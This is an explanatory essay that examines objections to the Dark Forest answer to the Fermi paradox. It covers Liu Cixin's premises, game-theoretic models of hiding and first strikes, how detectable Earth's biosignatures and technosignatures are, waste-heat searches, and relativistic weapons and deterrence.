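# Objections to the Dark Forest hypothesis: detectability, expansion and first strikes

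## The Dark Forest argument and what it assumes

The Dark Forest hypothesis is one proposed explanation for why humans have found no sign of intelligent life beyond Earth. It holds that civilizations are common, that they stay silent for fear of attack, and that they destroy any others they find. The name comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin, who pictures each civilization as an armed hunter moving quietly among the trees.

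The Dark Forest argument is a proposed answer to the Fermi paradox. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where everybody was. The universe holds an enormous number of planets, some of them presumably fit for life, yet searches for radio signals and other traces of aliens have found nothing. Anyone who thinks that aliens exist has to explain why practically none of them are visible. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) point out that this is hard to do, because a mechanism that hid 99 percent of civilizations would still leave the other one percent in view. They also argue that we may well be alone, in which case there is no silence to explain. The Dark Forest hypothesis can answer the first point, since it holds that civilizations that fail to hide are destroyed by others.

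### Liu's argument

In the prologue to the English translation of *The Dark Forest*, Liu (2015) presents the premises through a conversation between Ye Wenjie, a retired astrophysicist, and Luo Ji, a sociologist. Ye suggests that Luo Ji start a field called "cosmic sociology". She asks him to suppose that civilizations are about as numerous as the detectable stars, and offers two axioms. The first is that "survival is the primary need of civilization". The second is that civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. She says he will need two more concepts to derive a picture of cosmic society from these axioms, chains of suspicion and the technological explosion. She explains neither, so Luo Ji has to work out the rest himself.

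He reasons, roughly, that any two civilizations are potential rivals, because both grow and the matter they grow on is finite. If one discovers the other, it cannot tell whether its neighbour is friendly. Even if both are friendly, neither can be sure that the other knows this, so each has to consider that the other might strike out of fear, or might expect it to strike out of fear, and so on. This regress is called the chain of suspicion. People on Earth can often cut it short by talking, but across interstellar distances a question and its answer may take centuries.

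Liu argues that a strong civilization shouldn't ignore even a primitive one, because a technological explosion can make the weaker one dangerous faster than news of it can travel. An observer 300 light years away who looked at Earth today would see the 1720s, with a few steam engines and no electricity, and couldn't know about hydrogen bombs. Talking to another civilization and leaving it alone are therefore both risky, and the only course that seems safe is to destroy it at once. Since every other civilization can reason the same way, it is also prudent to stay hidden. In the novel, Luo Ji uses this as a deterrent, stopping an alien invasion by threatening to reveal the invaders to the rest of the universe.

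Much of this is older than Liu's book. *The 'Great Silence'* (Brin, 1983), a survey of explanations for the missing aliens, includes a scenario of "deadly probes", self-replicating machines that seek out young civilizations and wipe them out soon after they discover radio. One paranoid species in ten thousand might be enough to bring this about, and everyone else who knew about the probes would have good reason not to leak radio waves. Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski's novel *The Killing Star* (1995) comes closer to Liu, because its attackers act out of prudence. SFIA's *Terrifying Assumptions About Aliens* (2026), a short video from Isaac Arthur's channel on the far future, lists the novel's three assumptions about any alien species: it puts its own survival first, it did not become dominant by being meek, and it assumes that others think likewise. The novel also has a weapon that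 favours the attacker, a mass moving at a good fraction of the speed of light, which is nearly impossible to stop. With such a weapon, the three assumptions make a more or less complete case for shooting first.

### Two claims under one name

In *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) sees an important change between Brin's generation of writers and Liu. As Smith reads the earlier writers, aliens hide because somebody out there may be a mass murderer, which he finds sensible. In Liu, mass murder is the rational policy for every species, which Smith finds absurd.

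The distinction divides the hypothesis into two claims. The *hiding claim* is that revealing your position lowers your chance of survival. The *striking claim* is that once you have found another civilization, the rational course is to destroy it at once. People who argue about the Dark Forest often mean only one of these claims, and not always the same one. *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* uses the name for the striking claim. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) uses it for the hiding claim, and calls pre-emptive destruction the "Berserker" hypothesis, after Fred Saberhagen's stories about killer machines. An argument can therefore refute the Dark Forest in one sense without refuting it in the other.

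The claims also depend on each other less than the novel suggests. Hiding makes sense if any dangerous civilization is listening, even if striking would be foolish for nearly every civilization. But Smith asks who would do the exterminating if all civilizations conceal themselves and their powers. Brin's one species in ten thousand is a possible answer, provided that it can find and kill its victims without making itself a target.

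### Why the two axioms are not enough

Changkun Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* (2026) reconstructs Liu's argument using game theory and checks the formal steps with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Dam's *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) examines sixteen treatments of the decision whether to strike, including Ou's. Ou's is especially useful for analyzing the argument because it separates hiding from striking and states what each requires.

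The first result is that Liu's two axioms do not imply the Dark Forest. Two civilizations could satisfy both axioms, putting survival first and growing on the same finite matter, and each still have a reliable way to verify the other's intentions. If each can confirm that the other will not strike, waiting is better than striking, which uses resources and removes no threat. And if no hostile civilizations remain, detection does no harm, so a civilization does better to reveal itself and gain any benefits of contact. Both claims then fail. Ou gives further counterexamples, such as a treaty that some stronger power enforces, or defences so good that first strikes never succeed.

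To get the Dark Forest back, Ou adds five conditions:

- There is no authority that can enforce agreements between civilizations.
- Intentions are unverifiable. A hostile civilization can send any message that a friendly one can, so a message leaves the receiver's estimate of the danger where it was.
- Light-speed delay makes every exchange slow. For two civilizations a distance d apart, a question and its answer take at least 2d/c, where c is the speed of light.
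- Technological explosion is possible, meaning that a civilization's capability can jump by an arbitrarily large factor within one such exchange.
- Striking first brings an advantage, at least for some combinations of success rate and cost.

The second and fourth assumptions are versions of Liu's own concepts. The novel relies on the other three without stating them as axioms. Ou shows that the argument needs all five, because without any one of them, part of the conclusion can fail.

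None of the five is obviously true, and some, such as delay, are matters of degree. In repeated dealings, two sides can keep the peace if each would answer a strike by striking in every later round and both care enough about the future. Ou turns this into a limit on the round-trip delay multiplied by the yearly rate at which a civilization discounts the future. Suppose that mutual restraint yields 3 per round, striking a neighbour who holds back yields 5, and mutual striking yields 1. Peace then holds if the product is at most ln 2, about 0.69. A civilization that discounts the future by 1 percent a year can keep the peace with neighbours up to about 35 light years away, and one that discounts it by 0.01 percent a year can do so out to almost 3,500. Very patient civilizations therefore partly escape the argument from delay. However, the calculation assumes that a civilization survives a strike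 and can retaliate in later rounds, whereas Liu's strikes destroy their targets.

The threat from a technological explosion also rests on the assumption that a civilization that becomes able to destroy its neighbour will be willing to do so. Ou writes the basic threat from another civilization as π = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − γ), where p is the probability that it is hostile now and γ is the probability that a civilization which is not hostile now grows into a lethal threat before anyone can check. If p is 1 percent and γ is 20 percent, π is about 21 percent, nearly all of it from γ. Ou acknowledges that the assumption of willingness, which is built into γ, is a reading of Liu's concept and does not follow from it. Without that assumption, the threat in this example falls back towards 1 percent.

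The chain of suspicion is also weaker than it sounds. If civilizations are alike and would strike only at a level of fear above the basic threat π, the chain stops at its first step. Fear grows toward certainty if, at each further step of reasoning, the share of friendly civilizations that would strike out of fear equals the current level of fear. After n steps the fear is then 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ⁺¹. Starting at 10 percent, it rises to 19, then 27, and passes 90 percent after 21 steps, and it approaches certainty from any starting point above zero. But this assumption requires some friendly civilizations to strike when they feel almost no fear. Until a revision in September 2026, Ou's essay wrongly stated that the chain always ends in certainty.

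Ou's formal model leaves out Liu's second axiom, and its proofs rely on the fear of extinction. Competition for finite matter may still make civilizations more dangerous to one another, which would raise π.

### When hiding pays

Ou's case for hiding rests on a comparison of two expected outcomes, and most of the objections to the hypothesis are objections to some term in it. The terms are:

- λR, the probability that others detect a civilization that reveals itself, and λH, the probability that they detect one that hides;
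- ρD, the probability that a civilization goes extinct once others have detected it, and ρ0, the probability that it goes extinct while undetected;
- M, the size of the loss if it goes extinct;
- B, the benefits of open contact, such as trade, and C, the cost of hiding.

A civilization that reveals itself can expect −[λRρD + (1 − λR)ρ0]M + B. One that hides can expect −[λHρD + (1 − λH)ρ0]M − C. Subtracting one from the other, hiding is better exactly when

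(λR − λH)(ρD − ρ0)M > B + C.

A civilization should hide if the expected loss it avoids by hiding exceeds the benefits of contact plus the burden of hiding. That expected loss is how much hiding lowers the chance of detection, multiplied by how much detection raises the chance of extinction, multiplied by how bad extinction would be.

Some hostile civilizations are enough to make detection dangerous, so this reasoning does not require most to be hostile, nor does it require the chain of suspicion. The more civilizations there are, the more potential attackers a detected one faces. Suppose, for example, that a civilization has a 30 percent chance of being detected if it reveals itself and a 10 percent chance if it hides, and that detection raises its risk of extinction from 1 percent to 5 percent. Hiding then lowers that risk by 0.2 × 0.04, or 0.8 percentage points, and is worthwhile as long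 as B + C is less than 0.008M.

Detectability affects the first bracket. Smith's objection that Liu has "assumed away the existence of very powerful telescopes" implies that λH is not much lower than λR, because a capable observer can find a planet whether or not anyone there is broadcasting. If λH in the example rises from 10 to 29 percent, hiding is worthwhile only when B + C is below 0.0004M, a twentieth of the previous threshold.

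Objections from expansion concern both C and ρD. C has to include everything a civilization gives up to stay inconspicuous, which is a great deal if it could otherwise settle other stars, as the fast-spreading "grabby" aliens of some models do. A civilization spread over many stars is also harder to kill, which may lower ρD.

Doubts about first strikes also lower ρD. If interstellar attacks usually fail, or require so many resources that few civilizations launch them, detection is not very dangerous. If ρD is 1.1 percent instead of 5 percent and the other numbers keep their original values, the limit on B + C drops to 0.0002M.

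The argument has a less familiar weak point in ρ0. Hiding helps only if attackers wait for a sign of life before they strike, because they are selective or short of probes. If Brin's deadly probes visit every star regardless, they kill silent civilisations along with noisy ones, ρ0 rises towards ρD, and hiding gives almost no protection.

The best general defence of the hypothesis against all these objections is the size of M. With the pessimistic values for both detectability and strikes, hiding lowers the risk of extinction by only 0.01 × 0.001, or one in a hundred thousand. A civilization should still hide if it counts its own extinction as more than a hundred thousand times worse than the loss of B + C, and that ratio is not outlandish for a species that puts survival first. A critic therefore has to show that one of the brackets is zero or negative, or that B + C is also very large.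 Showing that concealment works badly or that attacks are rare is not enough. A large M supports the claim about striking much less, because Ou finds a minimum level of fear, set by how often strikes fail, below which even an enormous M does not make striking worthwhile.

This defence handles the objection from expansion worst. A finite M can stand for "survival before everything else" only if a civilization's other possible gains have an upper limit, and Ou's proofs require M to be more than twice that limit. A civilization that stays hidden around one star may be giving up a galaxy, or many. If such gains have no limit, no finite M outweighs them all, and the hider has to fall back on refusing any amount of gain for even the smallest increase in safety. A large M also favours anything else that makes extinction less likely. If spreading to other stars protects a civilization from asteroids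 and its own mistakes better than silence protects it from hunters, a larger M strengthens the case for expanding.

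## Whether a civilization can hide

Hiding is worthwhile only if it makes a civilization appreciably harder to find, and there are reasons to doubt that it can. The simplest is that life is detectable from a distance long before there is a civilization to hide it. Astronomers look for *biosignatures*, remotely observable signs of life, and the best-known is the oxygen that plants and microbes have put into Earth's air. Oxygen absorbs a narrow band of deep red light at 0.76 micrometres. *From Anoxic to Oxic Earth* (2026), which models how Earth's light would have looked at different points in the planet's history, finds that this band is the clearest tracer of the change from air without oxygen to air with it.

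According to *How to Characterize Habitable Worlds and Signs of Life* (2019), a distant observer could have detected oxygen or ozone together with methane on Earth since about two billion years ago in infrared light, and since some time between 0.8 and 2 billion years ago in visible light. The Milky Way is some 100,000 light years across, so in two billion years, light carrying these signs of life could have crossed it about 20,000 times. The first radio signals, sent by Marconi in 1895, are now about 130 light years away and have passed fewer than one in a million of the galaxy's stars.

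The two-billion-year figure is somewhat generous. *False negatives for remote life detection on ocean-bearing planets* (2017) describes a possible early peak in oxygen, followed by more than a billion years in which oxygen and ozone were mostly too scarce to detect. The evidence is firmer for roughly the last 540 million years. *Earth as an Exoplanet* (2018) reports that the oxygen bands were relatively strong for almost all of that time. Light could cross the galaxy 5,400 times in that period, so using the shorter figure hardly affects the argument.

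### How far Earth's technology shows

Oxygen reveals life, but not a civilization. Detecting a civilization requires a *technosignature*, a remotely observable sign of technology, and most of Earth's are faint. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) calculated how far away humans could detect a copy of Earth. They assumed current instruments and a few upcoming ones, such as the Square Kilometre Array, a very large radio telescope, and a six-metre space telescope. They counted a signal as detected if it was five times as strong as the noise after one hour of observing for radio signals, or 300 hours for air pollution and city lights.

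| Sign of technology | Greatest distance, in light years |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar | 12,000 |
| Radio commands to distant spacecraft | 65 |
| Laser links to spacecraft | 5.9 |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution, at its 1980 peak | 5.7 |
| Mobile phone networks | 4.0 |
| The Voyager probes' transmitters | 0.97 |
| City lights | 0.036 |
| The extra warmth of cities | 0.0005 |

The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, slightly too far for anyone there to detect Earth's phone networks. Radar can be detected from much farther away, but astronomers send it only occasionally and in narrow beams, and an observer has to be in the path of one. These beams have been travelling for only a few decades, so they are nowhere near 12,000 light years from Earth.

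Defenders of hiding often reply, correctly, that radio leakage fades with distance. Its strength falls with the square of the distance. Detecting the phone networks from 1,000 light years, 250 times the limit in the table, would take a receiver about 62,500 times as sensitive. That would require an enormous array, though perhaps one within reach of a civilization thousands of years older than ours.

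Better telescopes will make pollution easier to find. NASA hopes to launch the Habitable Worlds Observatory in the 2040s, with a mirror of about six to eight metres, to photograph at least 25 potentially habitable planets. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis (2025) asked what it could learn about Earth in ten scenarios set a thousand years from now. In up to eight of them, it could detect raised levels of carbon dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which together point to industry. In the other two, the air is the same as it was before agriculture, and the telescope would find no technology. A clean civilization can apparently hide its industry, but not its biosphere, because the air in all ten scenarios is still 21 percent oxygen.

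Mapping a planet's surface is much harder. Turyshev (2025), in *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets*, finds that conventional telescopes fall two to five orders of magnitude short. The Sun could make up the difference, because its gravity bends passing light to a focus that begins about 550 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-like Exoplanets with the Solar Gravitational Lens* (Turyshev, 2026) simulates a one-metre telescope 650 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, looking at a twin of Earth 98 light years away. The Sun projects an image of the planet 1.3 kilometres wide. The telescope moves through the image and measures the light at 128 × 128 points for half an hour each, for a total of 341 days. A computer can then reconstruct a map showing details roughly 200 to 230 kilometres across.

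Smith expects such a lens to show mountains and oceans. On these figures, it would show oceans and continents but not individual mountains or ordinary cities. Haqq-Misra and colleagues think it could reveal large surface features in the two clean scenarios. The simulation assumes that the spacecraft can reach its position and steer precisely. The craft must also sit exactly opposite its target, so the method is better suited to inspecting a planet already under suspicion than to searching the galaxy for one.

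### Masking a planet with lasers

A civilization might try to hide its planet from telescopes. When a planet passes in front of its star, the star dims slightly, and astronomers have found many planets through these transits. Kipping and Teachey (2016) propose in *A Cloaking Device for Transiting Planets* that a civilization could mask the dimming by aiming a laser at the observer's star during each transit, adding back as much light as its planet blocks.

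Cloaking a planet with lasers takes surprisingly little power. Earth could hide from a survey like that of NASA's Kepler telescope with a peak of about 30 megawatts, for about ten hours a year. A cloak for all wavelengths takes about 250 megawatts, and some 6,000 lasers if the observer's instrument can distinguish wavelengths as finely as the one on the James Webb Space Telescope. Masking only the absorption by oxygen and ozone takes the least power, about 160 kilowatts, but it hides only the signs of life, not the planet itself.

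The main difficulty is that each beam covers a single target, so the civilization has to know who might be watching and roughly where they are. Kipping and Teachey concede that other methods of observation also defeat the cloak. A planet's gravity makes its star wobble, and a wobble without the expected transit might arouse suspicion. Direct imaging would show the oxygen that the lasers had masked. Only about one star in 200 lies where observers could see Earth cross the Sun, so observers at the rest would have to use another method anyway.

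### Waste heat

Clean air and silent radios do nothing about heat. By the second law of thermodynamics, turning energy into useful work also produces waste heat, and *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) takes the amount to be roughly equal to the energy used. A civilization has to radiate this heat into space or grow steadily hotter. Astronomers write the balance as

α + ε = γ + ν′,

where each term is a share of the starlight available. A civilization takes in captured starlight (α) and energy from other sources (ε), and gives off waste heat (γ) and other emissions, such as radio or laser light (ν′). To lower γ, it must use less energy or send more away as ν′, which anyone in the path of the beam could see. It could also radiate at a lower temperature, where its heat is harder to notice, but the radiating surface then has to grow with the inverse fourth power of the temperature. Going from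 300 kelvin, about room temperature, to 30 kelvin takes 10,000 times the area.

Concealment therefore limits how much a civilization can do, although the limit is high by human standards. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, roughly a twenty-trillionth of the Sun's output, and no existing search for waste heat would detect that from another star. These searches target Dyson spheres, swarms of collectors that capture a sizeable share of a star's light, and galaxies full of them.

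The galaxy searches have found nothing. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) showed only that no resolved galaxy in its search area had more than 85 percent of its starlight reprocessed. In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) examined 19,617 galaxies and concluded that at most about one in 6,200 turns starlight equal to at least 21 percent of the Milky Way's total into heat at 300 kelvin.

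Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, object that Huang's method treats all of a galaxy's mid-infrared light as possibly artificial, and so can never pick out a candidate. This is a fair objection to a search, but it matters less for an upper limit, because the assumption only makes the limit more cautious. Their own search uses a much smaller sample of 129 galaxies and models the stars, dust, black holes and possible Dyson swarms of each one together. They tested it on 1,419 artificial cases and could detect swarms that captured as little as 4 to 5 percent of the starlight in galaxies that form few new stars. None of the real galaxies needed a swarm to explain its light. Because the sample is so small, they can conclude only that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies host swarms capturing a quarter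 of the starlight.

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala, searched about five million individual stars within 1,000 light years and in 2024 reported seven candidates, all red dwarfs with more infrared light than expected. The James Webb Space Telescope has now looked at two of them. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report in *Project Hephaistos* that in both cases the extra light comes from a dusty galaxy far behind the star. The galaxies appear about one arcsecond from the stars, too close for the original search to separate them, because its survey telescope blurs together anything within 6 to 12 arcseconds.

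Background galaxies may well explain the other five too. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) describes radio sources close to three of them, which suggests this explanation. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in a companion *Project Hephaistos* paper, find that the stars look ordinary and that the remaining excesses have no clear explanation. Zackrisson and colleagues think dusty galaxies could account for all seven, but existing counts cover only brighter galaxies of this type, which are far too rare to explain them.

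We would expect searches to find nothing whether civilizations hide or don't exist. The galaxy searches are evidence against a universe in which many civilizations use a large share of their galaxy's light. If fear keeps civilizations from doing so, they are giving up almost all the energy within their reach, a large disadvantage of hiding that the hiding condition must include.

### Smith's dilemma

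Smith turns these points into a dilemma. If the most advanced civilizations can see us, they can kill us, and on Liu's reasoning they should check every star and destroy any civilization they find. Earth's survival then needs explaining. If everyone hides instead, it is again unclear who does the destroying.

Destroyers could plausibly stay hidden until somebody sees them attack, because wrecking a planet takes little energy compared with a star's output. By a common estimate, the impact that killed the dinosaurs released as much energy as 100 million megatons of TNT. A swarm that catches one millionth of the light of a star like the Sun would collect that much in under 20 minutes, ignoring losses, and would be too thin for any of the searches above to detect.

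Earth's survival is harder to explain. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) raises the same puzzle about technological civilizations in general. If they have been common in the galaxy's history, it is odd that life here has evolved for billions of years without obvious interference. The paper gives two plausible explanations. Such civilizations may have been very rare, or they may be deliberately hiding from us and leaving Earth in its natural state. Neither fits Liu's hypothesis well, because his hunters are common and don't leave their neighbours alone.

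The most promising reply for a defender of the Dark Forest is that hunters may have noticed Earth's oxygen long ago and ignored it because it showed life but not yet a civilization. Microbes threaten nobody, and living planets may be too common to attack them all. The energy required gives this some support, since sterilizing a planet is much harder than wrecking a civilization. If that means boiling the oceans, it takes about 4 × 10²⁷ joules, or four months of the same swarm's output, and sterilizing a billion living planets would take 300 million years.

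But this reply fits badly with the technological explosion. If a civilization can become dangerous before signs of it reach a hunter, let alone before the hunter's weapon arrives, a hunter that waits for a technosignature has waited too long. It would do better to strike planets with life early or station probes near them. If hunters can safely wait, they lose much of the reason Liu gives for attacking primitive civilizations.

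Another reply, which is correct, is that a century of radio without an attack proves very little. Even with a weapon that travels at almost the speed of light, only a hunter within about 65 light years could have heard the first signals and already struck Earth. But this reply applies only to radio. Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen for long enough that every hunter in the galaxy could have detected it and responded thousands of times over.

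Searches may find nothing because hunters have already destroyed the loud civilizations. That would require hunters who see well and reach far, and the better they see, the less likely they are to have missed a planet with 21 percent oxygen. So either they ignore life until it develops technology, or Earth has been lucky. Luck is a possible explanation, because anyone who asks why their planet survived must live on one that did, however rare such planets are. But it gives no reason to think that silence protected Earth.

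## Whether striking first pays

Liu says that a civilization that finds another should always attack it. In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou tests this on two civilizations that have located each other and can either strike or wait. Launching a strike is a loss of K, and extinction is a loss of M. A strike succeeds with probability q, and the other side strikes with probability r.

A civilization that waits dies if the other side strikes and succeeds, so its expected loss is rqM. One that strikes removes the threat if it succeeds. If it fails, which has probability 1 − q, it has revealed itself, and the target's return strike kills it with probability q. Its expected loss is therefore (1 − q)qM + K. Striking is better when this is smaller than rqM, and dividing both sides by qM gives

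r > 1 − q + K/(qM).

A civilization should strike first only if the chance that the other side will attack is greater than the chance that a first strike will fail, plus a term for the resources the strike would use.

Suppose that K is negligible and that the basic threat π, the share of civilizations that strike whatever the other does, is 5 percent. If strikes succeed 90 percent of the time, the threshold is 10 percent. A civilization that expects only that 5 percent to strike should wait, because its risk of extinction is 4.5 percent if it waits and 9 percent if it strikes. If it expects everyone to strike, waiting carries a 90 percent risk, so it should strike first. Restraint and striking are both equilibria, since each is the best reply when others do the same.

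To choose between striking and waiting, game theorists ask which is *risk-dominant*, meaning the better choice if a neighbour that is not already hostile is equally likely to do either. With a 5 percent chance (π) that the neighbour is already hostile, the total chance of an attack is 52.5 percent. If strikes succeed 90 percent of the time, waiting carries a 47 percent risk of extinction and striking 9 percent, so striking is risk-dominant. If they succeed 30 percent of the time, waiting carries a 16 percent risk and striking 21 percent, so waiting is risk-dominant. Striking becomes risk-dominant when the chance that a strike succeeds, q, exceeds (1 − π)/2, here 47.5 percent. Ou proves that if each side has a slightly inaccurate estimate of q, both settle on the risk-dominant course.

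The threshold also determines whether the chain of suspicion reaches certainty. If the basic threat is 5 percent and the threshold is 10 percent, no friendly civilization strikes, so the chain stops at its first step. If the basic threat were 12 percent, every friendly civilization would strike, and fear would rise to certainty in one step. The chain can also stop partway, when friendly civilizations have different thresholds. If one in five would strike at a fear of 5 percent and the rest only above 50 percent, fear rises from 5 percent to 24 percent and stays there.

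Whether restraint is stable therefore depends heavily on how one interprets the technological explosion. If strikes succeed 90 percent of the time, the basic threat of 21 percent in the earlier example exceeds the threshold, and only mutual striking is stable. Without the assumption that civilizations able to destroy their neighbours are also willing to, the threat is close to 1 percent, and restraint is stable again.

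Ou's payoffs favour the striker in one respect, because they assume that a successful strike always prevents the other side's. Across interstellar distances, however, a strike can't stop a weapon that is already on its way, so if both sides launch before either weapon lands, striking only adds a risk of retaliation. For neighbours 100 light years apart, a first strike prevents only attacks that the other side would have launched at least a century later. Striking first is therefore more useful against a neighbour that may eventually become dangerous than against one that is about to shoot, which is the fear that drives the chain of suspicion.

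### Two simulated universes

Ou also ran two simulations, with twelve runs of 3,000 steps for each setting. In the first, selection acts on behaviour. A hundred civilizations sit at random points on a map whose opposite edges join. Each inherits two traits, whether it broadcasts and whether it strikes whatever it detects. Ten percent are hostile and always strike. Strikes travel at the speed of light and succeed 70 percent of the time. A failed strike provokes a return strike, and any strike may expose the attacker to everyone else. When a civilization dies, a copy of a survivor takes its place, with occasional mutations, and survivors with more peaceful contacts leave more copies.

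Silence spread in every run, with broadcasters falling from 70 percent to at most 5 percent. The striking trait fell to 2 percent or less, although striking is risk-dominant at these settings. Ou explains that detection is rarely mutual in this universe, so most of the civilizations a striker kills had not found it. Failed strikes and exposure harm the striker more than the occasional prevented attack helps it. Striking persisted only when 30 percent of civilizations were hostile, strikes succeeded 95 percent of the time and no third party could see them. Even then, it was the majority trait in only four of the twelve runs.

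In the second simulation, each civilization estimates the danger from the strikes it has seen and then applies Ou's formulas. Civilizations start small, at different times and places, and grow. Occasionally, one becomes five times as capable in a single step. The stronger an attacker is relative to its target, the more often it succeeds.

The outcome looks much more like Liu's forest. When non-hostile civilizations found others, they struck 68 percent of those at least five times smaller, 60 percent of those two to five times smaller, 1 percent of their equals and none that were larger. Only 13 percent of newcomers survived their first 100 steps. With all the hostile civilizations removed, the overall strike rate was 37 percent instead of 36.

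This behaviour depends on strong civilizations losing little when they strike. In the main runs, a strike set the attacker's loss at 0.0005M, equivalent to a 0.05 percent risk of extinction. When Ou raised the loss to 0.05M, the overall rate fell to 1 percent. Making strikes more visible to others reduced it to 14 percent, and removing the sudden jumps in capability reduced it to 18 percent. When all civilizations were equally capable and none grew, nobody struck first. Ou chose the settings, so the percentages can't be used as estimates for the real universe, but the comparisons show that pre-emption requires a large gap in strength and a small loss to the attacker.

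According to Dam, Kwan Hong Tan's two models from 2026 support the same conclusion. In *Reconstructing the Dark Forest as a Bayesian Game*, a civilization strikes only if its belief that the other is hostile passes a threshold. *When Does a Dark Forest Emerge?* simulates civilizations that enter and leave a galaxy, and a Dark Forest appears only under some conditions.

### The case for shooting first

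The best-known argument for striking is the *Hobbesian trap*, in which two sides that would both prefer peace attack because each fears that the other will. In *A Game of Stars* (2018), Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis describe the Cold War as a two-player game in which war is risk-dominant, meaning that it is the safer choice when each side is unsure what the other will do. They apply this result to first contact. Humans and aliens would have no shared context from which to learn each other's language, so they might never reassure each other. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis add that it might be premature to conclude that we should strike first.

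*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates a strong civilization watching a weaker one that may overtake it. A civilization loses 1 point if it is destroyed. "Selfish" civilizations lose nothing by attacking, while "weakly universalist" ones lose 0.1 points, for moral reasons. Selfish strong civilizations always attacked, but universalist ones never did if they treated the other side as rational and knew that it shared their scruples, because it would then have no reason to attack after overtaking them. When they thought the other side was as likely to be selfish as universalist, they attacked up to 23 percent of the time. The margin of error is nearly 25 percentage points, so the size of this effect is very uncertain, but the result suggests that even fairly decent civilizations may strike if they can't tell what the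 other wants.

The simulation assumes that attacks are instant, that everyone's location is known and that an attack on a weaker civilization always destroys it. In Ou's terms, q is 1, so a selfish civilization's threshold is zero and the slightest fear justifies a strike. Much of the simulation's result follows from that assumption.

Certain destruction is less far-fetched if the weapon is a mass moving at close to the speed of light. An object of mass m and speed v has kinetic energy mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1), which grows without limit as v approaches c. *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) gives the energies below for each tonne of weapon. The warning is the time between the arrival of light from the launch and the arrival of the weapon, if it is fired from 100 light years away.

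| Speed, as a share of the speed of light | Energy per tonne, in gigatons of TNT | Warning, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.107 | 900 |
| 50% | 3.33 | 100 |
| 75% | 11 | 33 |
| 99% | 131 | 1 |

A target that misses the launch would get much less warning. Korhonen estimates that a telescope as good as Hubble could spot a large probe moving at 12 percent of the speed of light 12 to 24 hours before it hit. If the probe were moving at 99 percent and were spotted at the same distance, the target would have 50 to 100 seconds, because the probe would arrive just after the light that revealed it.

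A tonne moving at 99 percent of the speed of light carries about 5.5 × 10²⁰ joules, which is 20 times the yield of the world's nuclear arsenal and about ten months of humanity's energy use. Matching the impact that killed the dinosaurs would take about 765 tonnes, or 660 years of humanity's energy use. The swarm described earlier, which catches a millionth of its star's light, could power that 765-tonne strike in about 30 hours, even if only 1 percent of the energy ended up in the weapon. For a civilization that far ahead of ours, the energy needed is trivial next to M.

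*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* describes civilizations with an unusually strong motive to strike early. They live on ships so fast that time on board runs 10,000 times slower than on Earth. Humanity's progress from hunting and gathering to building space probes would take about a year of their time, so other civilizations' technology would seem to them to advance explosively. They would also be easy to kill, since a 100-kilogram object left in a ship's path would hit it with roughly the energy of the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Ships could reduce this danger by varying their course, and the argument applies only to civilizations that choose to live this way.

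### Survivors and witnesses

Striking first could be dangerous for the attacker even if the weapon took few resources to build. Korhonen, who draws on the history of nuclear deterrence, argues that an attacker could never be confident of escaping retaliation, because its information about the target would be badly out of date. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart, and the attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its weapon arrived. With 100,000 civilizations, the delay would be nearly 900 years. In that time the target might have built habitats throughout its planetary system or settled other stars.

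Anyone who survived a first strike would know that somebody was trying to exterminate them. Five thousand survivors, growing by 1 percent a year, would number seven billion again in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen gives 700 years, which would take 2 percent growth.) Other civilizations might also see the attack and decide that the attacker was a danger to them. An attacker can't easily avoid both problems, because greater distances between civilizations mean fewer potential witnesses but also older information and more time for the target to have prepared.

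In Korhonen's formula, an attacker goes unpunished only if it identifies all the right targets, hits them, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and faces no third party that is able and willing to act. If it is 95 percent sure of each condition, the chance of punishment is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 percent. If it is 90 percent sure, the chance is 34 percent. By comparison, Korhonen suggests that the prospect of losing between 1 and 10 percent of everything they have is enough to deter human states.

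These probabilities are guesses, and multiplying them treats the four conditions as independent. The formula also leaves out the danger of waiting. If punishment is always fatal, an 18.5 percent risk of it raises the threshold for striking from 10 percent to about 21 percent in the example where strikes succeed 90 percent of the time. That makes restraint safer, but a civilization that was frightened enough would still strike. The Cold War offers some support for Korhonen, since American planners proposed a preventive war on the Soviet Union in the early 1950s and their government declined. But the two governments could talk to each other, and we can't learn much about aliens from one case.

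Korhonen points out that an advanced civilization worried about hostile neighbours could build decoys that look primitive, then destroy whoever attacks them. This is a particular problem for the pattern in Ou's second simulation, where strong civilizations attack weak ones because doing so looks safe.

In *The Dark Forest Rule* (2015), Chao Yu uses Liu's own reasoning to argue against striking. According to Dam's summary, Yu argues that no attacker can be sure a more advanced civilization isn't watching, so the safest response to finding a neighbour is to reduce contact and stay hidden. The fear that justifies hiding is therefore also a reason not to strike, because striking reveals the attacker. Ou reports a more exact version of this argument, in which striking on sight stops being an equilibrium if a strike is more visible to undetected civilizations than a hider is.

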